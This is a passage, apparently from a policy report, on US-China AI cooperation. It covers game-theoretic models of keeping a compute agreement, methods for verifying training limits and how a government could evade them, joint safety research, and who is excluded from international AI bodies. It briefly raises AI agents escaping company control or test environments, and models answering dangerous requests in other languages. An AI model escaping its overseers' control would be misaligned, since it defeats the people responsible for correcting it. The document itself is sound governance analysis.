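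A warning should start with the information needed to stop the agent. The side sending it could make it more credible through its actions. In the Kaohsiung case, the PLA could move its ships away from the port for a day while engineers repaired the computers. Chinese commanders might refuse, because moving would look like retreat, and Taiwan might use the time to bring in supplies. But an offer to move the ships would be better evidence of an accident than any message.

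Some American officials may fear that a reliable communication channel would make Beijing bolder, since the PLA could run more aggressive exercises if it thought it could explain any accident. But neither government can choose when an AI agent escapes a company's control, and such an escape could harm both countries.

Xi has given his officials a reason to keep such a line open. At his summit with Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, he called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to reduce misjudgments, according to Global Times. He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. They could use it to state publicly that AI warnings will continue even if either side suspends other talks.

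Beijing might still leave a call unanswered. American and Taiwanese commanders should therefore decide in advance what they will do while they wait, and not treat silence as proof of an attack. Beijing was also silent in 2001 and 2023, when it was not preparing for war.

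## Whether an agreement could be kept and checked

The AI dialogue and the incident channel leave each government free to build whatever AI it wants. A limit on development, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, would be much harder to sustain. Both governments would have to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. A crisis over Taiwan could undermine both conditions.

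### A simple model of keeping an agreement

Game theorists often describe this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every year, each government either keeps the agreement or cheats, and its payoff depends on what both of them do:

- *T* if it cheats while the other side keeps the agreement;
- *R* if both keep it;
- *P* if both cheat;
- *S* if it keeps the agreement while the other side cheats.

Each government does best if it cheats while the other complies (*T*), next best if both comply (*R*), worse if both cheat (*P*), and worst if it complies while the other cheats (*S*). In a single year, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get *P*, although both would prefer *R*. Repeating the game can change this, because a government that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation in later years.

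How much those later years matter depends on two more numbers. The discount factor *d* is the weight a government gives next year's payoff compared with this year's, and *h* is the yearly chance that a Taiwan crisis permanently ends cooperation. Suppose that cheating also permanently ends it, and that both sides then receive *P* every year.

It is easiest to count only what a government earns above *P*. Cooperation earns *R* − *P* this year. It survives into next year with probability 1 − *h*, and next year's payoff has weight *d*, so each year of cooperation is worth *d*(1 − *h*) times the year before. All the years together are worth

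(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)).

A cheat earns *T* − *P* once and nothing above *P* afterwards. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if

(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)) ≥ *T* − *P*,

which rearranges to

*d*(1 − *h*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, cooperation tolerates a yearly crisis risk of up to about 44% when *T* = 5, but only about 17% when *T* = 9. A government that cares less about the future tolerates less:

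| Discount factor | Highest tolerable *h* when *T* = 5 | Highest tolerable *h* when *T* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 29% | Cooperation never pays |

People who think a few months' lead in AI could settle the balance of power assume a large *T*. They probably also have a low *d*, since cooperation in ten years is worth little to a government that expects to have lost by then.

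Beijing suspended talks with Washington because of Taiwan about once every three years between 2007 and 2024. If each suspension had ended cooperation permanently, *h* would be about a third. The agreement could survive that at *T* = 5 but not at *T* = 9.

### What the model leaves out

Most of those talks resumed, and the prospect of resuming makes an agreement much easier to sustain. If cooperation has a 50% chance of resuming each year after a crisis, breaks last two years on average. With *T* = 9 and *d* = 0.9, each side then does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, even if the yearly chance of a crisis is as high as 92%. This assumes that neither side gains a decisive lead during a break, which is a safer assumption for talks on climate change than for a ceiling on AI training.

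Another assumption in the model is that the other side always notices cheating within a year. If it instead has a probability *q* of finding out in time to respond, a side that cheats gets *P* when caught in time and *T* otherwise. In a single round, a side does at least as well by keeping the agreement as by cheating if *q* is at least (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*), the same fraction as before. With the numbers above, inspectors would need a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time when *T* = 5 and a 75% chance when *T* = 9.

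*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an AI pause using this kind of reasoning. In its main example, the required chance of catching a cheat is only 32%, because cheating gains less. But 68% of cheats would then succeed, which might not reassure a defense ministry even if the average cheat brought no net gain.

Gan's main finding is that the longer a pause lasts, the less time there is to respond to cheating. He assumes a follower six months behind the leader. If both pause and the follower secretly resumes at once, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that resumes after one year needs 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7.

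The two sides need more intensive monitoring when they have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperation after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the pause is never worthwhile. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement should limit the growth of chip stocks as well as their use.

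### The case for and against cooperating

Much of the dispute over whether to cooperate at all depends on how people rank the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation reduces the danger of advanced AI for everyone and, with limited checks agreed by both sides, is unlikely to increase the risk of war. On that view, the payoff from mutual cooperation (*R*) is higher than the payoff from cheating while the other side cooperates (*T*), so neither government would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Talks are useful in a stag hunt because the main obstacle is distrust.

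Another, more modest argument for talking is that the incident channel would be useful even if the two sides never agreed on a limit.

American sceptics often fear losing their country's lead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this fear by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from badly controlled AI comes later. Trump's objection that guardrails could make the United States lose its lead follows the same logic.

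Some sceptics may even prefer a race to mutual restraint because they expect to win. The payoff from a race (*P*) is then higher than the payoff from mutual restraint (*R*), and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind and calls the ranking Deadlock. Inspections would not help in Deadlock, because neither side would want an agreement.

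The same paper shows how the risk of a disaster can make caution better than recklessness. Over a whole game, two cautious players can each expect 59 points, while two reckless players can each expect 68 if they avoid a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Caution is therefore better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that share a risk of disaster. Only racing can be sustained when the risk is low, either racing or restraint when it is intermediate, and only restraint when it is high. They think this might also apply to the United States and China. If so, better evidence about the danger could do more for cooperation than appeals to goodwill.

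Other sceptics expect Beijing to act in bad faith. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Neither agreement provided for routine inspections, so both are better arguments for verification than against agreements in general, though they show that a government can cheat on a large scale for years.

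Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that the United States might manage without Chinese cooperation for a time if it kept advanced chips from China and protected its own models from theft. It could then regulate frontier AI at home. The American lead is about half a year, which leaves little time for this.

Chinese critics suspect that talk of AI safety is a form of containment. Commentators in China already distrusted Washington's motives when news of the planned dialogue broke in July. After the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Beijing had similar suspicions about the 1963 treaty banning most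 nuclear tests, which it denounced as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb a year later.

The suspicion also has some basis. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that Washington develop chip checks to enforce its export controls and suggests the same checks could later verify international agreements.

The form of a limit would affect each country's relative position. If both countries froze their AI at its current level, the United States would stay ahead, which Chinese critics would call containment. If they set a ceiling above the best current models, China could catch up, which American sceptics fear. A ceiling somewhat above today's frontier might be negotiable if both governments cared more about the systems beyond it than about their relative position, but there is little sign of that yet. Kyle Chan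 of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Ways of checking

Suppose the two governments did agree on a ceiling for training runs. Inspectors would have to find the chips capable of a large run and then establish what those chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of evidence:

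- security features built into chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The chip features and monitoring devices still need a lot of research before they could withstand a determined government.

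If Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing could expel American inspectors in protest. This is a realistic possibility, since North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002. Washington could also expel Chinese inspectors. Some verification methods would work much better than others after an expulsion.

| Method | Readiness | After inspectors leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Possible within a year | Goes out of date, though factories outside China can still report new chips |
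| Location checks by the chip | Needs more secure hardware | Works until the government disconnects the chips |
| Data-center inspection | Possible now | Stops, but satellites can still find large sites |
| Power monitoring | Partly possible now | Mostly stops |
| Records of training runs | Needs a data center both sides trust | Old records remain useful, while new ones cannot be checked |
| Whistleblowers | Possible now | Can continue, at greater personal risk |

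#### Chip registers

Each country would declare its AI data centers, list the chips in them, and report every sale or move. Inspectors would check a random sample and leave cameras to show that nobody removed any chips. New chips are fairly easy to register because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

Existing chips are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, though roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

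If Beijing expelled the inspectors, the register would show only where chips had been before the inspectors left. TSMC could continue reporting its sales, but Chinese factories would probably stop reporting theirs, and a war might halt Taiwanese production. The gap in the records could also outlast the crisis. After Iran removed international monitoring cameras in 2022, nuclear inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges it had made.

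#### Location checks

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow down its location. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

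In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. A faster option would be to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that responds in their place. They thought this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

These checks don't require inspectors on site, so they could continue even if inspectors were expelled. But Beijing could disconnect the chips, and Washington would not know whether a chip that stopped reporting was switched off, in storage or training a prohibited model. An operating licence that expired unless both governments renewed it would be harder to evade, because a chip would stop working once its licence lapsed. But it would also let Washington shut down Chinese data centers during a war over Taiwan, so Beijing is very unlikely to agree to it. In July 2025 China's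 internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market.

#### Data-center inspection

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes on-site inspection as the most straightforward method and as usable now. Inspectors can arrive at short notice, count chips, and see how cables connect them. But inspections take a lot of labour and show little about what happens between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests some cheaper checks. An auditor could direct an employee with a video camera through the building, or demand that the owner return a randomly chosen chip within a few days. Both checks need the owner's cooperation, so Beijing could stop them at the same time as it stopped inspections.

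Satellites would still be able to detect large data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since one with 1,000 chips has cooling units like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government trying to hide a data center might conceal 10,000 chips and conceivably 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

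Satellite monitoring might be adequate if an agreement sets a high limit on training runs, but nearly useless if the limit is low. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 hidden H100 chips would reach the lowest limit in three days, 10²⁵ in a month, and the highest limit in eight years. At the same speed, 100,000 hidden chips would reach even the highest limit in less than ten months.

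#### Power use

AI data centers draw a lot of electricity at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Inspectors can therefore use electricity companies' records to find sites to check. They can't identify an AI site from those records alone, because aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide.

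Meters inside a data center can show whether its power use matches the work its operator has declared. If the operator claims that half the chips were idle but the site drew full power all week, inspectors have a reason to investigate. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to disguise the training.

If China expelled inspectors, it could also withhold the electricity records. The meters might keep sending readings, but nobody could confirm that they were still attached to the right cables. Satellites that detect heat might show whether a large site was operating, but not what it was running.

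#### Records of training runs

Data centers could keep a log of every job their chips perform. A verifier would choose some jobs at random, run parts of them again and compare the results. It would then add up the chip time used by the logged jobs and check whether the remaining time was enough for a forbidden training run.

This requires very complete records if the ceiling is low. A site with 20,000 H100s provides about 175 million chip-hours a year. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 of those hours, or 0.4%. If false records covered only those hours, a verifier would need about 750 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a false record. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the whole site four years. Several sites could also share a run, so verifiers would have to combine records from many sites.

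Neither government would want to send its companies' code and data to the other's computers, so the repeat runs need a data center that both trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A data center in a third country would at least stay open if the two sides expelled each other's inspectors.

If inspectors were expelled and later returned, they could still check the work done before the crisis, provided companies had kept their original records and regularly deposited digital fingerprints of them abroad. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a record but exposes any later change to it. Inspectors would have much less basis for trusting records that companies wrote while the inspectors were away.

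#### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Large training runs need many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63%. During a crisis over Taiwan, patriotism and fear could reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, which would lower the chance of at least one report to about 10%.

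Interviews with staff would stop as soon as the interviewers left the country, but whistleblowers could still report violations if they had a safe way to send a message or could leave the country themselves. They may take years to come forward, though. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons program when he defected in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

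Intelligence agencies would keep spying with or without an agreement. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it hard to verify what the agencies report. Washington might be sure that China was cheating but unable to prove it without exposing its source. An agreement could at least protect spy satellites. Washington and Moscow set a precedent in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring their arms control treaties.

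### How long an agreement could survive without inspectors

Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent layers of verification, so that a weakness in one does not undermine the others. A Taiwan crisis could defeat this plan, because Beijing could end inspections and interviews and cut off the monitoring devices with a single order. Satellites, spying and whistleblowers would be the most likely to continue, but they are weakest against small, well-hidden sites.

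Declared sites would be an even more urgent problem than hidden ones. A country with a million H100s in declared data centers could exceed even the 10²⁷ ceiling about a month after monitoring stopped. Beijing's past suspensions of talks with Washington lasted from about a month to more than two years. A ceiling on training could therefore last through only the shortest of these suspensions, unless the other side were willing to wait without knowing what was happening at the sites.

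Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. That presumption would be risky here, because Beijing might be keeping to the ceiling and protesting only about Taiwan. If Washington treated the expulsion as proof of cheating and resumed large training runs, Beijing would probably follow, and the agreement would collapse even though neither side had broken the ceiling before the expulsion.

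A notice period before withdrawal might give both governments time to settle the dispute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data center build has taken so far. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets 12 months, during which the departing country would help others confirm that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. Neither Beijing nor Washington seems likely to accept that condition. Even four months' notice helps only if inspectors stay until the end, and a government angry about Taiwan might not let them.

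Inspectors from countries such as Singapore or Switzerland might be able to stay when Americans could not. But when Iraq expelled the American members of a UN weapons inspection team in November 1997, the UN withdrew nearly all the others in protest, and the team returned about a week later. An AI agreement could instead require the remaining inspectors to continue, so that Beijing could protest against Washington without ending inspections of its data centers.

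A government could also reassure the other side by shutting down some of its largest data centers while the inspectors were away. Satellites might partly confirm the shutdown. This would be expensive, since those sites also serve ordinary customers, but the expense would make the gesture more convincing.

### Safety research that rivals can share

The two countries could start some of the technical work long before agreeing on a limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways in which joint research could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant hidden flaws. The paper concludes that researching verification and writing shared protocols carry less risk than joint infrastructure or model evaluations.

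Verification research is relatively safe to do jointly because the methods it produces are mostly for checking claims someone has already made. A method for proving how much compute a training run used, for example, does not make the next model better. Developing it could still expose details of chips or data-center security, and a dishonest partner might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing the work in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. American and Soviet scientists also worked together on verification in 1988, when they measured nuclear tests at each other's sites to compare ways of verifying a treaty that limited the size of explosions.

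Protocols record what both sides already know. The incident channel needs a common definition of an AI incident, and agreeing on one would not require access to anyone's models. The two countries could also agree on standards for protecting a model's trained parameters from theft without describing how any company guards them. Published standards would remain available to both sides even if Beijing suspended meetings over Taiwan.

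Shared computers are riskier, because a cluster built for safety research can also train more capable models. Some testing software is already public, so sharing it would reveal little.

Evaluations are difficult to share because a good test of a dangerous ability can teach a rival how to bring it out. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which evaluators found useful but which also improved models at many tasks. A test of whether a model can attack power grids might also reveal weaknesses in the grid. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share.

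Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could be safe or risky, depending on what is shared. Officials could safely compare how long before release they test a model, who must approve the results, and how they make sure the model a company submits is the one it later sells. They would have good reason to keep the hardest cyber and biological test questions secret.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, a more dangerous rival than China, the basic idea behind the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. Both countries were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. A reliable way to stop an AI agent from copying itself onto other computers might meet the same two conditions.

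Joint work of this kind might also make a later limit easier to keep. In Gan's example, if both countries make a verified commitment to the same level of safety research, the period in which a pause is worthwhile grows from about 19 months to more than 25. The research lowers the risk of disaster for both sides, so each has more to lose by breaking the agreement.

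## Who is left out of international AI rules

If the United States and China limited AI development, they would need help from other governments. Taiwanese factories would have to report the chips they make, and some inspectors might have to come from neutral countries. Yet none of the main international AI bodies has all three of the United States, China and Taiwan as members. Poorer countries often belong to these bodies but have little influence in them.

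### Four ways to be left out

A government can lack a say in AI rules for several reasons:

- A rule or another member's veto bars it, as happens to Taiwan at the United Nations.
- The organisers do not invite it. Britain invited China but not Taiwan to the first AI summit, in 2023.
- It refuses to take part. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.
- It has a seat but little influence, which is a common worry about poorer countries in UN talks.

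Governments are left out for different reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy. An invitation may be enough for a government that has not been invited, but it won't help with one that has chosen to stay away. A barred government may be able to take part under another name. A government without influence probably needs trained staff and computing power more than another meeting.

Excluding some researchers can also lead others to withdraw. In March 2026, a leading AI conference barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. Several Chinese scientific groups then announced a boycott, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*.

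### The main bodies and their members

None of these bodies can force a government or a company to change how it develops AI.

| Body | Members | What it does | US, China and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews research and reports every year | American and Chinese experts; none from Taiwan |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Holds discussions and publishes a summary | US and China can attend; Taiwan has no seat |
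| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations | US and China attend; Taiwan does not |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Runs joint tests and publishes methods | US only |
| G7 process | Seven countries and the EU | Maintains a voluntary code for AI developers | US only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 countries by August 2026 | Promotes cooperation and training | China only |
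| Pax Silica | 24 signatories after June 2026 | Coordinates supply chains | US is a member; Taiwan takes part without signing |

#### The United Nations

The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

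The number of countries in the Dialogue gives it a better claim to represent the world than any smaller group has, but also makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the danger as settling for the lowest common denominator. Unlike the Geneva session, the 2027 session is supposed to produce common understandings on priority subjects.

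#### Summits, testers and the G7

The AI summits have no fixed membership. Each host chooses whom to invite, and invited governments do not always accept the result. China and the United States both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, but the United States and Britain declined. China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

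The network of testing institutes does more technical work. The American testing centre CAISI founded it in November 2024. Besides the United States, its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network, previously called the "International Network of AI Safety Institutes", now concentrates on the science of measurement.

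*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise in which members tested how well AI models followed safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and no single institute has the speakers to test every language.

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Companies can report on how they follow the code, and other countries can declare their support for the process, but only G7 members control it.

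#### WAICO and Pax Silica

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) notes that no major Western democracy joined.

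Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, mainly concerns securing supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its founding declaration is not binding. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains that proposes five working groups, including one on security. It also calls for cooperation in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026).

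Some countries have joined both camps. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, as a member of Pax Silica. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the testing network. Joining both may become harder, since Washington was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Countries in both camps could carry technical ideas between them, so forcing them to choose would remove one of the few remaining connections.

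### How the United States turned away from the UN

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help countries develop. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, dealt with building poorer countries' ability to use AI. Both were non-binding and passed without a vote.

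The resolutions differed mainly in how they defined the problem. Karman Lucero of Yale Law School wrote in the Taipei Times that year that Washington approached AI talks as a way to manage specific risks, while Beijing put politics first. The Chinese resolution asked for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI development, which could also be read as a complaint about American export controls. But both texts were vague enough that each government could support the other's without giving up much.

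The United States did not block the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, but that November it voted in a General Assembly committee against a resolution on autonomous weapons. It had supported similar texts in earlier years. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps governments improve their cyber defences. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, at the end of December 2026. Nearly every country accepted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

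In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the American objection that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia.

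The objection seems overstated for a panel that only reviews research. It makes more sense as a warning that governments could later cite the panel's findings to demand binding rules. The American refusal is also only partial. Two of the panel's experts come from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and Washington sent working-level officials to Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

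Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the United States lets Beijing write the rules by staying away. According to Chinese figures they cite, China filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations in 2025 and sought to lead work on 285 standards. If other countries copied Chinese rules on training data and registration, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to build special versions or leave those markets.

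A government can file many proposals that nobody adopts, so the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate about this. They also consider Chinese-built infrastructure the most important way for Chinese rules to spread. A ministry that buys its data center from Huawei and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese rules whether or not an American diplomat attends the Dialogue. Attendance would help more in the standards organisations, where engineers argue over the wording.

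### Poorer countries and the limits of a seat

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Dialogue already gives every UN member a seat, but it is less clear what a government with few AI specialists can do with it.

In Geneva, somebody asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Even if they agreed, they could not give orders to the American and Chinese companies that build frontier models.

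Poorer countries also want different things from these talks. In consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means acquiring the computers, data and trained people needed to use and regulate AI. A ministry that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's claims about it, so capacity-building and safety overlap more than the ranking implies.

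WAICO appeals to these governments because it offers practical help. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Split equally among the 38 members alone, that is only about 26 places each per year. WAICO may also become another body where these governments have a seat but little influence, because China proposed it, hosts it and has far more AI expertise than the other members.

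Kenya's work in the testing network may be a better example of influence. Kenya is the only African member, and its officials took part in the joint language tests. A developer would find it hard to dismiss a demonstration that its popular model gives dangerous answers in Swahili, even if the report came from a small country.

### Whether Western-led bodies should admit China

A testing network without China has no regular way to compare methods with the people who test some of the world's most widely used models. Members can examine Chinese open-weight models themselves, but only after release.

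Membership could also make the bilateral incident channel easier to use. If American and Chinese testers had already agreed on how to measure whether an AI agent can escape its test environment, they would lose less time arguing over terms in an emergency. The network's members could also ask Chinese testers about surprising results.

One argument against admitting China is that sharing tests of dangerous AI abilities with a rival is risky. Members share sensitive results more freely in a small group of friendly governments, and might stop if Chinese officials were present.

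Another objection is that China's definition of AI "safety" also covers political content. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese standard under which developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. That category includes politically sensitive material as well as dangerous instructions. If China helped to write a common safety test, it might ask for models to lose marks for discussing the Tiananmen crackdown or calling Taiwan a country. Other members could refuse, but they would then spend their meetings on politics.

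It is also uncertain who would represent China. In February 2025 several Chinese universities, laboratories and state institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to deal with foreign testing institutes. Because its members are separate organisations, a foreign government might not know whether the association's statements bind Beijing.

Britain tried a compromise in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China to Bletchley Park over objections from some in his own party, but Chinese officials did not join the smaller meeting on the second day, where friendly governments discussed testing with AI companies. The testing network could similarly let China join groups on terminology, statistical methods and language tests, while the current members kept the most dangerous cyber and biological tests to themselves.

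The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for governments and businesses inside and outside the network. Chinese testers can already read it, but they cannot help write the next one. If they applied its methods to their own models and shared the results, the network's members would have some evidence of whether closer cooperation was worthwhile.

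### Three readings of Resolution 2758

Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing treats its presence in an international body as a question of sovereignty. The legal argument begins with Resolution 2758, which the UN General Assembly adopted by 76 votes to 35 on 25 October 1971. The resolution recognised the PRC's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the Nationalist leader in Taipei, but did not mention Taiwan by name.

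Beijing maintains that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 confirmed its one-China principle and that Taiwan therefore has no right to its own seat at the UN. Chinese officials add that a US proposal to seat both governments failed. UN lawyers have since adopted much of this position and describe Taiwan as a province of China with no separate status.

Washington reads the resolution as deciding only who represents China at the UN. On this view, it did not settle who owns Taiwan and does not stop UN agencies from working with Taiwanese experts. The United States supports Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in the work of organisations that only states can join, but not its membership in them.

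The PRC has never governed Taiwan, and the Taiwanese government argues that a vote on China's UN seat therefore could not give Beijing the right to represent the island's people.

The text favours Washington and Taipei, because it contains nothing about territory. But a better legal argument would not get Taiwan into the UN, because a new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where China has a veto. The specialised agencies usually follow UN practice, and China has enough allies to win most votes on Taiwan.

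Taiwan is left out of the UN's AI work too. The UN invited member states and "relevant stakeholders" to apply to speak at the Global Dialogue, so a Taiwanese university could in principle have applied. But the UN has often turned away visitors with Taiwanese passports from its buildings. Taiwan is also not a member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that works on technical standards for AI and telecommunications.

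Beijing can relax its position when it likes the government in Taipei. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, mostly under President Ma Ying-jeou, who sought closer relations with China. The invitations stopped after Tsai Ing-wen, who was more sceptical of Beijing, took office, although the resolution's wording had not changed.

### Taiwan's own AI rules

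Taiwan has built much of what it would need to contribute to international work on AI rules. In December 2025, its legislature passed an AI Basic Act, which sets out principles such as human autonomy, transparency and accountability. The act puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge and requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to develop an AI risk classification system compatible with those used abroad. It contains no fines for AI companies, so its effect will depend on the regulations that follow.

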